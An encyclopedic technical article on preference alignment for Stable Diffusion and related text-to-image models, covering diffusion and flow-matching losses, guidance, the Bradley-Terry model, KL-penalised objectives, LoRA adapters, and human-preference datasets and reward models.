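# Preference Alignment of Stable Diffusion and Similar Text-to-Image Models

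## How Stable Diffusion works and what preference alignment adds

Stable Diffusion is a family of models that generate images from a text description, called a prompt. The CompVis research group at LMU Munich and the companies Runway and Stability AI released the first version in August 2022. They published the weights and the code, so anyone with a suitable graphics card could run the model and train it further. The original training used captioned images from the web. Preference alignment comes afterwards and takes far fewer training steps. It adjusts the model to produce more images that people would pick. The training signal comes from human judgements about which of two images is better for the same prompt, or from the scores of a network trained to imitate such judgements.

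### From prompt to image

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) proposed the design underlying Stable Diffusion in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Most of the data in a digital image describes detail that the eye barely registers, and a model that works on pixels uses computation on all of it. They therefore trained an autoencoder first. Its encoder compresses an image into a latent, a small grid of numbers, and its decoder turns the latent back into an image. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the grid is eight times smaller than the image in each direction and has four channels, so a 512 by 512 colour image is reduced from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

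A text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, and the program draws a latent of pure random noise. At each step, the denoiser takes in the noisy latent, the current noise level and the text vectors, and predicts the noise. A sampler then removes part of that noise, and the result goes into the next step. Podell, English and colleagues (2023) used 50 steps for the comparison images in *SDXL*. Finally, the decoder converts the clean latent into pixels in a single pass.

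The text influences the image through cross-attention. Each position in the denoiser's internal representation of the latent produces a query vector $Q$, and each text vector produces a key $K$ and a value $V$. The position receives an average of the values, weighted by how well its query matches each key: $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^T/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in each query and key. The denoiser repeats this in many layers at every step.

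### The two pretraining losses

Pretraining never runs the whole chain. It takes the latent $x_0$ of a training image, picks a noise level $t$ at random, mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t$, and asks the denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ for the noise, given the encoded caption $c$:

$$L_{\text{noise}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2\,\right]$$

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL use this loss. Version 3 and its successor 3.5 use flow matching. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, connect image and noise by a straight line,

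$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1,$$

where $x_1$ is the noise and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Along this line the latent changes at the constant rate $x_1 - x_0$, the velocity, and the denoiser $v_\theta$ learns to predict it:

$$L_{\text{velocity}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|v_\theta(x_t, t, c) - (x_1 - x_0)\|^2\,\right]$$

To make an image, the sampler starts at $t=1$ and walks back in small steps, subtracting the step length times the predicted velocity.

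The two losses differ mainly in how much weight they give each noise level, because on the straight path an error in the velocity equals an error in the noise divided by $1-t$. That weighting matters a good deal. Esser and colleagues compared 61 formulations, and the straight path with uniformly drawn $t$ had an average rank of 5.67, behind the older noise-prediction loss at 2.88. Drawing middle values of $t$ more often improved its average rank to 1.54. The similarity between the losses also helps with alignment, as the same group took a preference method that other researchers had written for noise prediction and applied it to their flow-matching model.

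### Guidance

A denoiser that simply follows its training tends to give images that match the prompt only loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, devised the standard remedy. At each step the sampler runs the denoiser twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one ($\varnothing$), and pushes the result away from the second prediction:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)$$

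The model must also learn to denoise without a prompt, so training occasionally omits the caption. The rate for version 1.3 was 10 per cent, according to the list of version 1 checkpoints on Hugging Face, a site that hosts model weights. Sources define the guidance weight differently. *Generative Models* (2026) uses a single number that corresponds to $1+w$. At 0 the prompt has no effect, at 1 the model samples as trained, and above 1 guidance takes effect.

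If the predictions were exact, guidance would multiply the probability of each image by a power of $p(c \mid x)$, the probability that the prompt belongs to that image. Ho and Salimans warn that this holds only loosely for a real network, but it still explains why guidance improves individual images and reduces variety. Images that could belong to several prompts become rare, and the remaining ones are more alike. When two images both plainly show what the prompt asks for, the formula does not account for which one people would prefer.

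### Versions 1.5, SDXL and 3.5

| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoiser | U-Net, 860 million parameters | U-Net, 2.6 billion | Transformer, 8.1 billion (Large) or 2.5 billion (Medium) |
| Text encoders | CLIP ViT-L | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | the same two and T5-XXL |
| Latent channels | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Usual resolution | 512 × 512 | about 1024 × 1024 | about 1 megapixel (Medium: 0.25 to 2) |
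| Pretraining loss | noise | noise | velocity |

A U-Net is a mostly convolutional network that shrinks the latent, processes it and enlarges it again. The transformer in version 3 cuts the latent into patches and processes them in one sequence with the text vectors, so information flows both ways between image and text. CLIP and OpenCLIP are networks trained to match pictures with captions. T5 is a pure language model with 4.7 billion parameters, but it helps mainly with rendering written text. When Esser and colleagues removed it, raters judged the images equally attractive. Against the full model, the reduced model won 46 per cent of comparisons on prompt following and 38 per cent on rendering written text.

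The extra latent channels raise the limit on sharpness, because a generated image can be no sharper than the autoencoder's reconstructions. The GenEval benchmark checks whether the requested objects, colours, counts and positions appear in an image. Version 1.5 scores 0.43, SDXL 0.55, and the largest version 3 model 0.68 before any preference training. Version 1.5 gets the relative position of two objects right 4 per cent of the time.

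### Why captioned images do not teach preference

Both pretraining losses are lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of its training images, including their faults. SDXL's predecessors often drew cats and people with the top of the head missing. Podell and colleagues traced this to a routine step in data preparation that cropped images at random to make them the same size, so the models learned to draw cropped images. More generally, Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024) write in *Alignment of Diffusion Models* that a pretrained model can produce a technically plausible picture that misses a detail of the prompt or the artistic quality the user had in mind.

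In the SDXL paper, Podell and colleagues asked people to choose their favourite among images from four systems. SDXL with its optional refinement model received 48.4 per cent of the choices and SDXL alone 36.9, compared with 7.9 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 6.7 for version 2.1. Yet SDXL scored worst of the three models compared on FID, which measures the distance between the statistics of generated images and those of real photographs. This disagreement between FID and people's choices is suggestive rather than decisive, because the photographs came from COCO, a small collection of everyday scenes, and not from SDXL's training data.

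Better pretraining also produces images that people prefer. Esser and colleagues found that lower pretraining loss on held-out images correlated closely with higher human preference as their models grew. Some apparent failures to match people's taste also come from poor training captions. When the same group replaced half of the original captions with more detailed machine-written ones, a smaller test model's GenEval score rose from 43.3 to 49.8 per cent. But pretraining improves preference only indirectly, and it offers no way to make a model of a given size produce more of the images people prefer.

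One fix is to train on better images. Stable Diffusion did this early on, when version 1.2 continued from version 1.1 for 515,000 steps on a subset of images that an automatic predictor had rated as attractive. This supervised fine-tuning keeps the pretraining loss and changes only the data. It pulls the model toward every selected image, including its accidental features, and provides no examples of what to avoid. A comparison provides such an example by pairing a better image with a worse one for the same prompt. What the two images share mostly cancels out, so the model learns mainly from their differences.

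*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared two training methods on the same images. For each prompt, the model made eight images, and five automatic scorers ranked them. One run fine-tuned the model on the best image alone, and the other trained it on the best and worst images as a pair. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged over the five scorers, the model fine-tuned on the best images beat the original 50.9 per cent of the time, barely more than half, while the model trained on pairs beat it 74.8 per cent of the time. With SDXL, the figures were 43.1 and 74.2 per cent, so fine-tuning on the best images made that model worse.

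The size of that gap may not generalize. The training images came from a sampler run for only ten steps, and Hu and colleagues suggest that copying these low-quality images harmed the model. Fine-tuning on good photographs would not have that problem. The same scorers were also used to choose the pairs and evaluate the result. Still, the experiment shows that pairs can improve a model even when both images in them are poor.

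### The Bradley-Terry model

To train on comparisons one needs a link between "people chose this image" and a number. Nearly all the work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed in 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each image $x$ has, for a prompt $c$, a hidden score $r(c,x)$, and that the chance of the winner $x^w$ beating the loser $x^l$ depends only on the difference:

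$$P(x^w \succ x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Two images with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while an image that scores 1 point higher has a 73 per cent chance and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95 per cent chance. A reward model is a network that learns $r$ by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(c,x^w)-r(c,x^l))$ over many human choices. This loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the absolute level of the scores for any one prompt has no meaning.

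The preference model cannot represent circular preferences. If one image beats a second and the second beats a third, the model implies that the first beats the third, but a group of people with different tastes can easily vote for the third over the first. Hu and colleagues make this their main objection and propose a method that works from win probabilities instead, which raised the average win rate on version 1.5 from 74.8 to 78.5 per cent. Circular preferences probably don't explain the gain, because the training labels came from averaging the ranks of five scorers, which puts the eight images for each prompt in a single order. A more likely cause is the method's other new feature, which keeps the image model close to its own previous state as well as to the original one.

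### Reward minus a penalty for drifting

Given a score, most preference alignment aims at one objective, at least on paper:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\;x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(c,x)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid c)\big)$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the model being trained and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before alignment. The KL divergence is the average, over images generated by $p_\theta$, of the logarithm of the ratio of each image's likelihood under $p_\theta$ to its likelihood under $p_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is needed because the score is only an estimate, and unrestricted training to raise it will produce images that score well without being better, a problem known as reward hacking.

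The objective has an exact solution, $p^*(x\mid c) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{r(c,x)/\beta}$. A simple example shows the effect of $\beta$. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce a photograph or a painting for a prompt, and 60 per cent of people prefer the photograph. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the photograph's reward is then about 0.41 higher. With $\beta = 1$, the aligned model produces the photograph 60 per cent of the time, matching the share of people who prefer it. With $\beta = 0.1$, it produces the photograph 98 per cent of the time, so the 40 per cent who prefer the painting almost never get one. Alignment also reweights what the reference model can already produce, so an image that was extremely unlikely before alignment needs a very high reward to appear.

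For diffusion models, neither $p_\theta(x\mid c)$ nor the divergence can be computed directly, because the same image can arise along countless denoising paths. Liu and colleagues describe the usual solution, which treats denoising as a chain of separate decisions and adds up a divergence for each step. The sum is an upper bound on the true divergence. When each step samples from a Gaussian with fixed variance, its term reduces to a scaled squared distance between the two denoisers' predictions, so the penalty requires only one extra pass through the reference model.

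Esser and colleagues applied preference alignment to Stable Diffusion 3, which was already a strong model. They froze the pretrained weights, added LoRA adapters (small trainable matrices) and trained these on preference pairs, for 4,000 iterations on the 2-billion-parameter model and 2,000 on the 8-billion-parameter model. Human raters preferred the aligned images for general quality and prompt following, though the test covered only 128 prompts, with about three votes per comparison. The larger model's overall GenEval score rose from 0.68 to 0.71. Its counting score rose from 0.66 to 0.73, but its score for placing objects in the right position fell from 0.40 to 0.34.

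### The parts of a training framework

Software for preference alignment varies a lot in detail, but it nearly always has the same seven parts, and the run by Hu and colleagues can serve as an example:

- **Prompt set:** prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of human choices between generated images.
- **Image source:** the model itself, with eight images per prompt.
- **Preference signal:** the average rank from five scorers.
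- **Loss:** a logistic loss on pairs.
- **Reference model:** the frozen pretrained model.
- **Trained weights:** those of the denoiser. In most work the autoencoder and the text encoders stay as they are.
- **Evaluation:** win rates against the original model on three sets of test prompts.

Liu and colleagues' survey covers three relevant families of training methods. The first learns from a fixed dataset of preference pairs. The second, reinforcement learning, has the model generate images, scores them, and makes the denoising steps that led to high-scoring images more likely. The third, reward-gradient methods, differentiates the score and backpropagates the gradient through the image into the denoiser.

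| Part | Fixed pairs | Reinforcement learning | Reward gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt set | comes with the pairs | needed | needed |
| Image source | stored winners and losers | rollouts from the current model | images from the current model, with gradients kept for some steps |
| Preference signal | which image won | any score | a differentiable reward model |
| Loss | logistic, on the pair | step likelihoods weighted by score | the negative score |
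| Reference model | needed in the standard form | optional, for a KL penalty | optional, for a KL penalty |
| Trained weights | denoiser or adapter | denoiser or adapter | denoiser or adapter |
| Evaluation | needed | needed | needed |

The borders are soft. Hu and colleagues put a pair loss on freshly generated images, which borrows the image source of reinforcement learning.

### Why the old versions are still the test models

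Preference training needs access to the weights, which ruled out the best-known commercial systems of 2022, such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney. Stable Diffusion was open, and version 1.5 is small enough for a university group to train many times over. Podell and colleagues defended the open release of SDXL by arguing that nobody can properly check or build on a model whose construction is secret. Later versions were open too. Stability AI's *Introducing Stable Diffusion 3.5*, from October 2024, lists ease of further training as a design priority and says the company deliberately kept more variation between images from the same prompt, although this made their aesthetic level less even. That is a reasonable trade for someone planning to add a preference stage.

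Hu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL in May 2026, although stronger open models such as FLUX.2 and Ideogram 4 were available. Habit may be part of the reason, but the older models also make comparisons easier. A new method has to beat earlier ones, and downloading a competing method's trained weights takes much less computation than repeating its training. Hu and colleagues downloaded weights for two competing methods on version 1.5, but left both methods out of their SDXL results.

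The drawback of this convenience is uncertainty about newer models. After training on preference pairs, SDXL beat its original version about as often as version 1.5 beat its own, so the gain persisted in a denoiser three times the size. But both are U-Nets with the same pretraining loss, and neither had been through a preference stage like the one Esser and colleagues gave version 3. A model that has already had such a stage is harder to improve, and results on version 1.5 are weak evidence of how much improvement is left.

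## Choosing which parts of the model to train

Preference training could change any of the three networks in Stable Diffusion, but most runs change only the denoiser. The choice affects the cost of the run, which faults training can repair, and whether the result still works with the adapters and tools that others have built for the same model.

### Why the denoiser is the usual target

The denoiser determines what appears in the picture and where, and most training losses act on it directly. Diffusion-DPO, the pair-based method that Stability AI's researchers adopted for Stable Diffusion 3, adds noise to the preferred and rejected images in a stored pair, then compares the trained denoiser's errors on them with those of the frozen reference model. Computing the loss doesn't require decoding an image, so no gradient reaches the decoder.

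The same is true of DDPO, an early reinforcement-learning method that Black, Janner and colleagues introduced in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Its loss needs the likelihoods of the denoising steps, which come from the denoiser. The decoder and the scorer are needed only to produce a score for the final image. A gradient could reach the text encoder in both methods, since the encoder's vectors feed the denoiser, but both leave it frozen.

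Later work trained the same part of the model but mostly used LoRA adapters instead of updating all of its weights. For example, Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method for flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, uses LoRA.

| Method | Base model | Weights trained |
|---|---|---|
| DDPO | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | the whole U-Net |
| Diffusion-DPO | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL | the whole U-Net |
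| Stable Diffusion 3's preference stage | its own 2- and 8-billion-parameter models | rank-128 adapters on all linear layers |
| Flow-GRPO | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | rank-32 adapters in the transformer |

### The autoencoder

Training the encoder shifts its latents away from those the denoiser was trained on, and stored latents and existing adapters no longer fit. *Quantitative Comparison of Fine-Tuning Techniques for Pretrained Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that tuning the encoder while adapting SDXL to radar images often made the latent space unstable and led to mode collapse, in which a model produces only a narrow range of images. The researchers settled on leaving the encoder fixed and tuning the decoder, along with the U-Net and the text encoders, in one final epoch limited to the last 15 per cent of the denoising schedule. Radar images are much further from SDXL's training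 data than anything in a preference dataset, so tuning the encoder might do less harm in preference training, but there is also less to gain from it.

A better latent space does improve results when a new denoiser is trained on it. *GuaVAE* (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion's original autoencoder, froze it, and trained a new diffusion model on it from scratch for 400,000 iterations on the ImageNet photo collection. FID, where lower is better, fell from 37.02 with the untuned autoencoder to 22.53. Training from scratch was a way to judge the autoencoder by itself, but it took far more iterations than Stable Diffusion 3's preference runs, which took 2,000 to 4,000.

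Tuning only the decoder leaves the latent space intact. *Image Tokenizer Needs Post-Training* (2025) adapted the decoder to the imperfect latents that autoregressive generators produce. These generators build an image piece by piece instead of denoising it. In *VA-$\pi$* (2025), which also worked with an autoregressive model, extended decoder tuning smoothed away texture and worsened FID from 14.36 to 22.99. Neither paper trained on preferences. Training the decoder on preferences could probably improve colour and fine texture, but it could hardly add a missing object or move one, because the latent has already fixed the layout.

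### The text encoder and TextCraftor

Freezing the text encoder has good practical advantages. A frozen encoder always gives the same vectors for the same prompt, so a run can compute them once and store them. Other people's adapters were also trained to work with those vectors. Freezing the encoder can also greatly reduce the number of parameters to train. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the T5 encoder alone has nearly twice as many parameters as the denoiser.

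In *TextCraftor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) froze the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained the CLIP text encoder instead. For each prompt, the model generated an image in 25 steps, and three reward models scored it: an aesthetic predictor, which uses only the image, and PickScore and HPSv2, which predict human choices for a given prompt. They backpropagated the combined score through the decoder and the frozen U-Net to update the text encoder. They also added a term that rewarded CLIP similarity between the image and the prompt. Without this term, training on the aesthetic score or PickScore alone pushed the model toward one kind of image regardless of the prompt.

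They also trained the U-Net with the same rewards, both by itself and after the text encoder. These are the average scores on 1,632 test prompts:

| Part trained | Aesthetic score | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.26 | 18.83 | 0.2703 |
| text encoder | 5.88 | 19.16 | 0.2805 |
| U-Net | 6.01 | 19.28 | 0.2867 |
| text encoder, then U-Net | 6.42 | 19.48 | 0.2900 |

Training the U-Net alone improved every score more than training the text encoder alone, which achieved between 62 and 83 per cent of the U-Net's gain. Training both did best, but it took 20,000 iterations instead of 10,000, so part of its lead may come from the extra training. All three scores also served as training rewards, so reward hacking may account for part of the gains. The problem appears in one of the paper's tests, where using the tuned encoder for all 25 sampling steps instead of 15 raised the aesthetic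 score slightly but lowered HPSv2 from 0.2828 to 0.2722, close to the untrained model's score.

Human raters preferred TextCraftor's images to those of the original version 1.5 in 71.7 per cent of comparisons, and to those of an early SDXL release in 59.7 per cent, which is good evidence that the method works. They also preferred TextCraftor's images to those of two models whose U-Nets were trained with DDPO, in 56.7 and 66.2 per cent. This doesn't settle which part to train, because DDPO is a different method and those U-Nets were trained on narrower sets of prompts, such as animals. The raters did not compare TextCraftor with the U-Net that Li and colleagues had trained with the same rewards as the text encoder.

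TextCraftor also complicates the argument from compatibility. Li and colleagues replaced one of SDXL's two text encoders with their tuned encoder, unchanged. They also used it with ControlNet, an add-on that steers generation with inputs such as sketches, and with a model that fills in missing parts of an image. They report better images in all three cases, but support this only with examples. If the improvement is real, a single training run of about 2,300 GPU hours could serve several models that share an encoder, whereas an adapter for version 1.5's U-Net cannot be moved to SDXL.

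Overall, the results moderately favor the denoiser as the first choice for training. Training the text encoder can only change the instructions the denoiser receives. Better instructions can bring out a style the denoiser can already produce, much as adding "highly detailed" to a prompt does, but they are unlikely to help it draw something it otherwise cannot.

### Text encoders that rewrite the prompt

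Some later work on the text side trains much less. *A Minimalist Method for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists one such method, ReNeg, which optimises only the embedding that guidance uses in place of the prompt.

Qwen-Image, an open model from Alibaba, uses a language model as its text encoder, which means the encoder can also write. *Think-Then-Generate* (Kou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains this encoder to reason about a prompt and rewrite it before encoding it. Given "Holiday celebrating the birth of Jesus Christ", the original model may depict Jesus, while the trained one draws a Christmas celebration. The method first fine-tunes the encoder on 7,000 prompts with reasoning and rewrites from Google's Gemini 2.5, then trains the encoder and the denoiser together with reinforcement learning. The encoder's reward is how well the images match the original prompt, averaged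 over all images from the same rewrite. The denoiser's reward also covers aesthetics and physical plausibility.

On WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require factual knowledge, Qwen-Image scored 0.61. Rewriting the prompts without any training raised the score to 0.65, supervised fine-tuning raised it to 0.74, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.79. Half of the total gain came from the supervised stage, which did not train the denoiser. The reinforcement-learning stage trained the language model and the denoiser at the same time, so we can't tell how much of its gain came from each. *ThinkGen* (2025) alternates between the two, training the language model with the denoiser fixed and then the denoiser with the language model fixed.

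Kou and colleagues checked whether the fine-tuned encoder still suited the denoiser by plotting its embeddings in two dimensions before and after the supervised stage. The two sets overlapped. This is a weak test, since such a plot can hide differences that matter to the denoiser, but the higher WISE score after that stage suggests that training did no serious harm. Because WISE measures knowledge more than visual appeal, the result supports training the encoder when prompts need interpretation but provides little evidence about whether doing so makes images more attractive.

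### How a LoRA adapter works

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the denoiser. A LoRA adapter freezes each chosen weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a trainable product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a layer with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs, $A$ is an $r \times d_{\text{in}}$ matrix and $B$ is a $d_{\text{out}} \times r$ matrix, where $r$ is the rank. $A$ reduces the layer's input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ turns these into a correction to the output, so a rank-32 adapter can change the output along at most 32 directions. $B$ normally starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

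A layer with 1,280 inputs and 1,280 outputs has 1,638,400 weights. A rank-32 adapter for that layer has $32 \times (1280 + 1280) = 81{,}920$ weights, or 5 per cent as many. At rank 128, as in Stable Diffusion 3's preference stage, the figure would be 20 per cent.

Most software also multiplies the correction by $\alpha/r$, where $\alpha$ is a constant that the user sets. Flow-GRPO used $\alpha = 64$ with rank 32, which doubles the correction. If $\alpha$ stays fixed, raising the rank shrinks this factor, so high-rank adapters can learn too slowly. A variant called rsLoRA divides $\alpha$ by $\sqrt{r}$ instead.

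The user also chooses which layers the adapter modifies. A common choice is the four projections in each attention block, which produce the queries, keys, values and output. Stable Diffusion 3's preference stage covered every linear layer, which gives the adapter more ways to change the model but adds more weights to train.

After training, the user can add $BA$ to $W_0$ once and run the model at its original speed. A separate adapter is a small file, and switching it off restores the reference model, so training needs no second copy of the denoiser. Users can also combine adapters. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes MapReduce LoRA, which trains separate adapters for different preferences and merges them at test time.

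### Full fine-tuning or an adapter

Few studies directly compare full fine-tuning with LoRA in preference training. Black and colleagues normally trained the whole U-Net at a learning rate of 0.00001. In one experiment on four prompts, they used LoRA and had to raise the rate thirtyfold, to 0.0003, to get comparable performance. Comparing the two methods at the same learning rate will therefore probably underrate LoRA.

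Full fine-tuning is still used. *DiT-Air* (2025) trained all of its model's parameters with gradients from HPSv2, on the 2,000 prompts where the model had scored worst. The trained model made fewer structural errors and followed prompts better, but HPSv2 sometimes gave very high scores to poor images, so the researchers had to stop training early. Training only adapters doesn't remove the risk of over-optimising a reward. When Flow-GRPO trained adapters on PickScore without a KL penalty, different random seeds gave nearly identical images.

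An adapter is the sensible default for a large model, mainly because of memory. Its quality relative to full training is less certain.

### What is known about rank

In *Understanding LoRA Rank Trade-offs in Diffusion Model Fine-Tuning*, Khazrak, Nejad and colleagues (2026) tested five LoRA ranks with all other settings fixed. They put adapters on the attention projections of a small U-Net and trained for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel images.

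| Rank | Share of weights trained | Peak memory | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04% | 2,048 MB | 131.4 |
| 4 | 0.09% | 2,049 MB | 124.1 |
| 8 | 0.17% | 2,050 MB | 124.2 |
| 16 | 0.34% | 2,053 MB | 132.3 |
| 32 | 0.69% | 2,074 MB | 131.6 |

They recommend small to moderate ranks. Rank 4 also did best with a small transformer and in a 20-epoch run of the U-Net. But the longer run weakens the case, because rank 4's FID worsened from 124.1 to 130.9 with more training, and the three ranks in that run ended within 1.5 points of each other. Differences of that size may well be noise, since FID was computed from only 2,000 images.

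Unlike preference training, the task also has no prompts, image comparisons or reward, and success is measured by how closely tiny images match a dataset. The recommendation of rank 4 therefore shouldn't be applied to SDXL or Stable Diffusion 3.5. The memory figures are more useful. A rank-32 adapter had sixteen times as many weights as a rank-2 adapter but needed only about 1 per cent more memory, so choosing a very low rank saves little at these sizes. Preference work has used ranks from 32 to 128, apparently more by convention than because anyone has shown they are needed.

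### Preference modules as guidance

It is also possible to leave the base model as it is and apply the preferences during sampling. Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, start from a copy of the model trained with Diffusion-DPO. At each step they run both the original and the copy, and exaggerate the difference between the two predictions:

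$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{pref}} - \epsilon_{\text{ref}})$$

This is the guidance formula with the preference-trained model in place of the prompted prediction. Setting $w = 0$ gives the original model, $w = 1$ gives the trained copy, and higher values extrapolate beyond it. If the copy had reached the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, $p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, the formula would correspond to sampling from $p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{wr/\beta}$, though only roughly, as with ordinary guidance. Raising $w$ would then have roughly the same effect as lowering $\beta$, but the user can set $w$ after training.

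A second version doesn't need a pair loss. It fine-tunes one copy on the winners and another on the losers, each with the ordinary pretraining loss, and uses the difference between them:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{ref}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{win}} - \epsilon_{\text{lose}})$$

As in a pair loss, what the winners and losers share should largely cancel out. The copies need only 500 training steps, compared with 2,000 for the single module, because $w$ amplifies what they learn. Jiang and colleagues argue that the shorter training limits overfitting to the preference data.

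They measured how often each method's image beat the original model's, averaged over six automatic scorers and two sets of prompts:

| Method | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 63.8% | 65.2% |
| One module | 63.7% | 70.3% |
| Two modules | 68.8% | 70.8% |

The single module improved SDXL but did not improve Stable Diffusion 1.5 beyond what Diffusion-DPO had already achieved. The version with two modules improved both. These results come from automated scorers, not human raters.

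The modules also work on models other than the one they came from. The single module raised the win rate of an SDXL already trained with Diffusion-DPO from 65.2 to 74.8 per cent. Two modules raised the win rate of the strongest model in the comparison, an SDXL trained with SPO, from 76.9 to 82.2 per cent. All of these models descend from the same SDXL, so they share its latent space and noise schedule. A module for SDXL would be useless on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a different latent space and noise schedule.

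Scores rose with $w$ up to about 6 and then fell, and high values made the images look less natural. The single module also doubles the sampling time, and the formula for two modules requires three predictions at each step. Jiang and colleagues avoid the slowdown by distillation, training one model to reproduce the combined prediction, and in their test the distilled model scored best. But distillation requires training the denoiser, and the user can no longer change $w$ or swap the modules. The modules best suit someone who wants to try different strengths, or to improve several related models without retraining each.

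A lighter variant, *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026), avoids the extra copies by adding a few trainable tokens to a frozen diffusion transformer. These tokens use the network's internal state to predict, while the latent is still noisy, how much people will like the finished image. The gradient of that prediction can steer each sampling step without changing the model's weights, but computing it adds work.

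## Obtaining preferences and turning them into a score

Every training run needs a way to tell better images from worse ones. People are too slow and expensive to judge every image a run generates, so researchers collect human comparisons once and reuse them, either as training pairs or to train a reward model that scores new images. For narrower goals, such as drawing the right number of objects, a program can compute the score without human comparisons.

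### Choices from users: Pick-a-Pic

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices from people who were generating images for their own purposes. In its web app, a user writes a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The app keeps the winner, replaces the rejected image with a new one, and repeats this until the user changes the prompt. In pilots, the researchers also tried showing four images, or two without a tie option. Two images with ties gave the best user engagement and the most agreement between raters.

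The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, early variants of SDXL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The app also varied the guidance weight, so some pairs contain images from two models and others contain images from one model at two guidance weights.

These users knew what they had wanted from the prompt, which an outsider has to guess. When Kirstain and colleagues asked friends and colleagues to predict the users' choices, they scored 68.0 per cent, where random answers would score 56.8. (Random answers beat 50 per cent because a tie on either side earns half a point.)

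The drawback is uneven coverage. Prompts that appear over 50 times make up less than 5 per cent of the distinct prompts in the original dataset but account for more than a third of its comparisons. Kirstain and colleagues compensated when training their reward model, PickScore, by giving less weight to comparisons with more frequent prompts.

The original Pick-a-Pic training set had 583,747 comparisons from 4,375 users. *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Wallace, Dang and colleagues) used the larger second version for Diffusion-DPO. About 12 per cent of its pairs were ties, which the researchers dropped because their loss needs a winner. That left 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts, or about 14 per prompt.

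### Choices from hired annotators

Paying annotators gives researchers control over the prompts and the instructions. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) took prompts and images from DiffusionDB, a public dataset collected from Stable Diffusion users. Annotators rated each image for its match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked each prompt's four to nine images. Ranking is efficient because ordering nine images yields up to 36 pairwise comparisons.

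Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, built a larger dataset, HPDv2, with images from several kinds of generator as well as real photographs. They used ChatGPT to strip style words from the DiffusionDB prompts, 15 per cent of which named the artist Greg Rutkowski. They told annotators to judge images by looks first, and to consider the match to the prompt only when two images looked about equally good. A badly distorted image should therefore lose to a better-looking one even if it matches the prompt better. For the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", a clean picture of a cat with elf ears beats a blurry, malformed one.

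*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces HPDv3, a dataset that extends HPDv2 with images from newer generators and professional photographs. Annotators had to agree with a panel of artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs before they could start, and 9 to 19 annotators judged each pair in the main task. The dataset also includes choices that Midjourney users made on Discord.

| | Pick-a-Pic v2 | ImageReward | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
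|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | users of a web app | hired annotators | 57 hired annotators | hired annotators and Midjourney users |
| Prompts | the users' own | DiffusionDB | DiffusionDB (rewritten) and photo captions | HPDv2's, new photo captions and Midjourney users' own |
| Images | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike, early SDXL | Stable Diffusion | 9 generators and photographs | 16 generators and photographs |
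| Comparisons | 851,293 without ties | 136,892 | 798,090 | 1.17 million |

### Training a reward model from pairs

A reward model starts from a backbone, a network that already relates images to text. Training then adjusts it to produce one number for each image and prompt. PickScore and HPSv2 use CLIP, which encodes the prompt $c$ and the image $x$ as separate vectors. The score is their inner product times a learned constant $T$:

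$$s(c,x) = T\; E_{\text{text}}(c)\cdot E_{\text{image}}(x)$$

ImageReward uses BLIP to combine text and image features through cross-attention, then a small network turns the result into a single score. HPSv3 takes a similar approach with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters.

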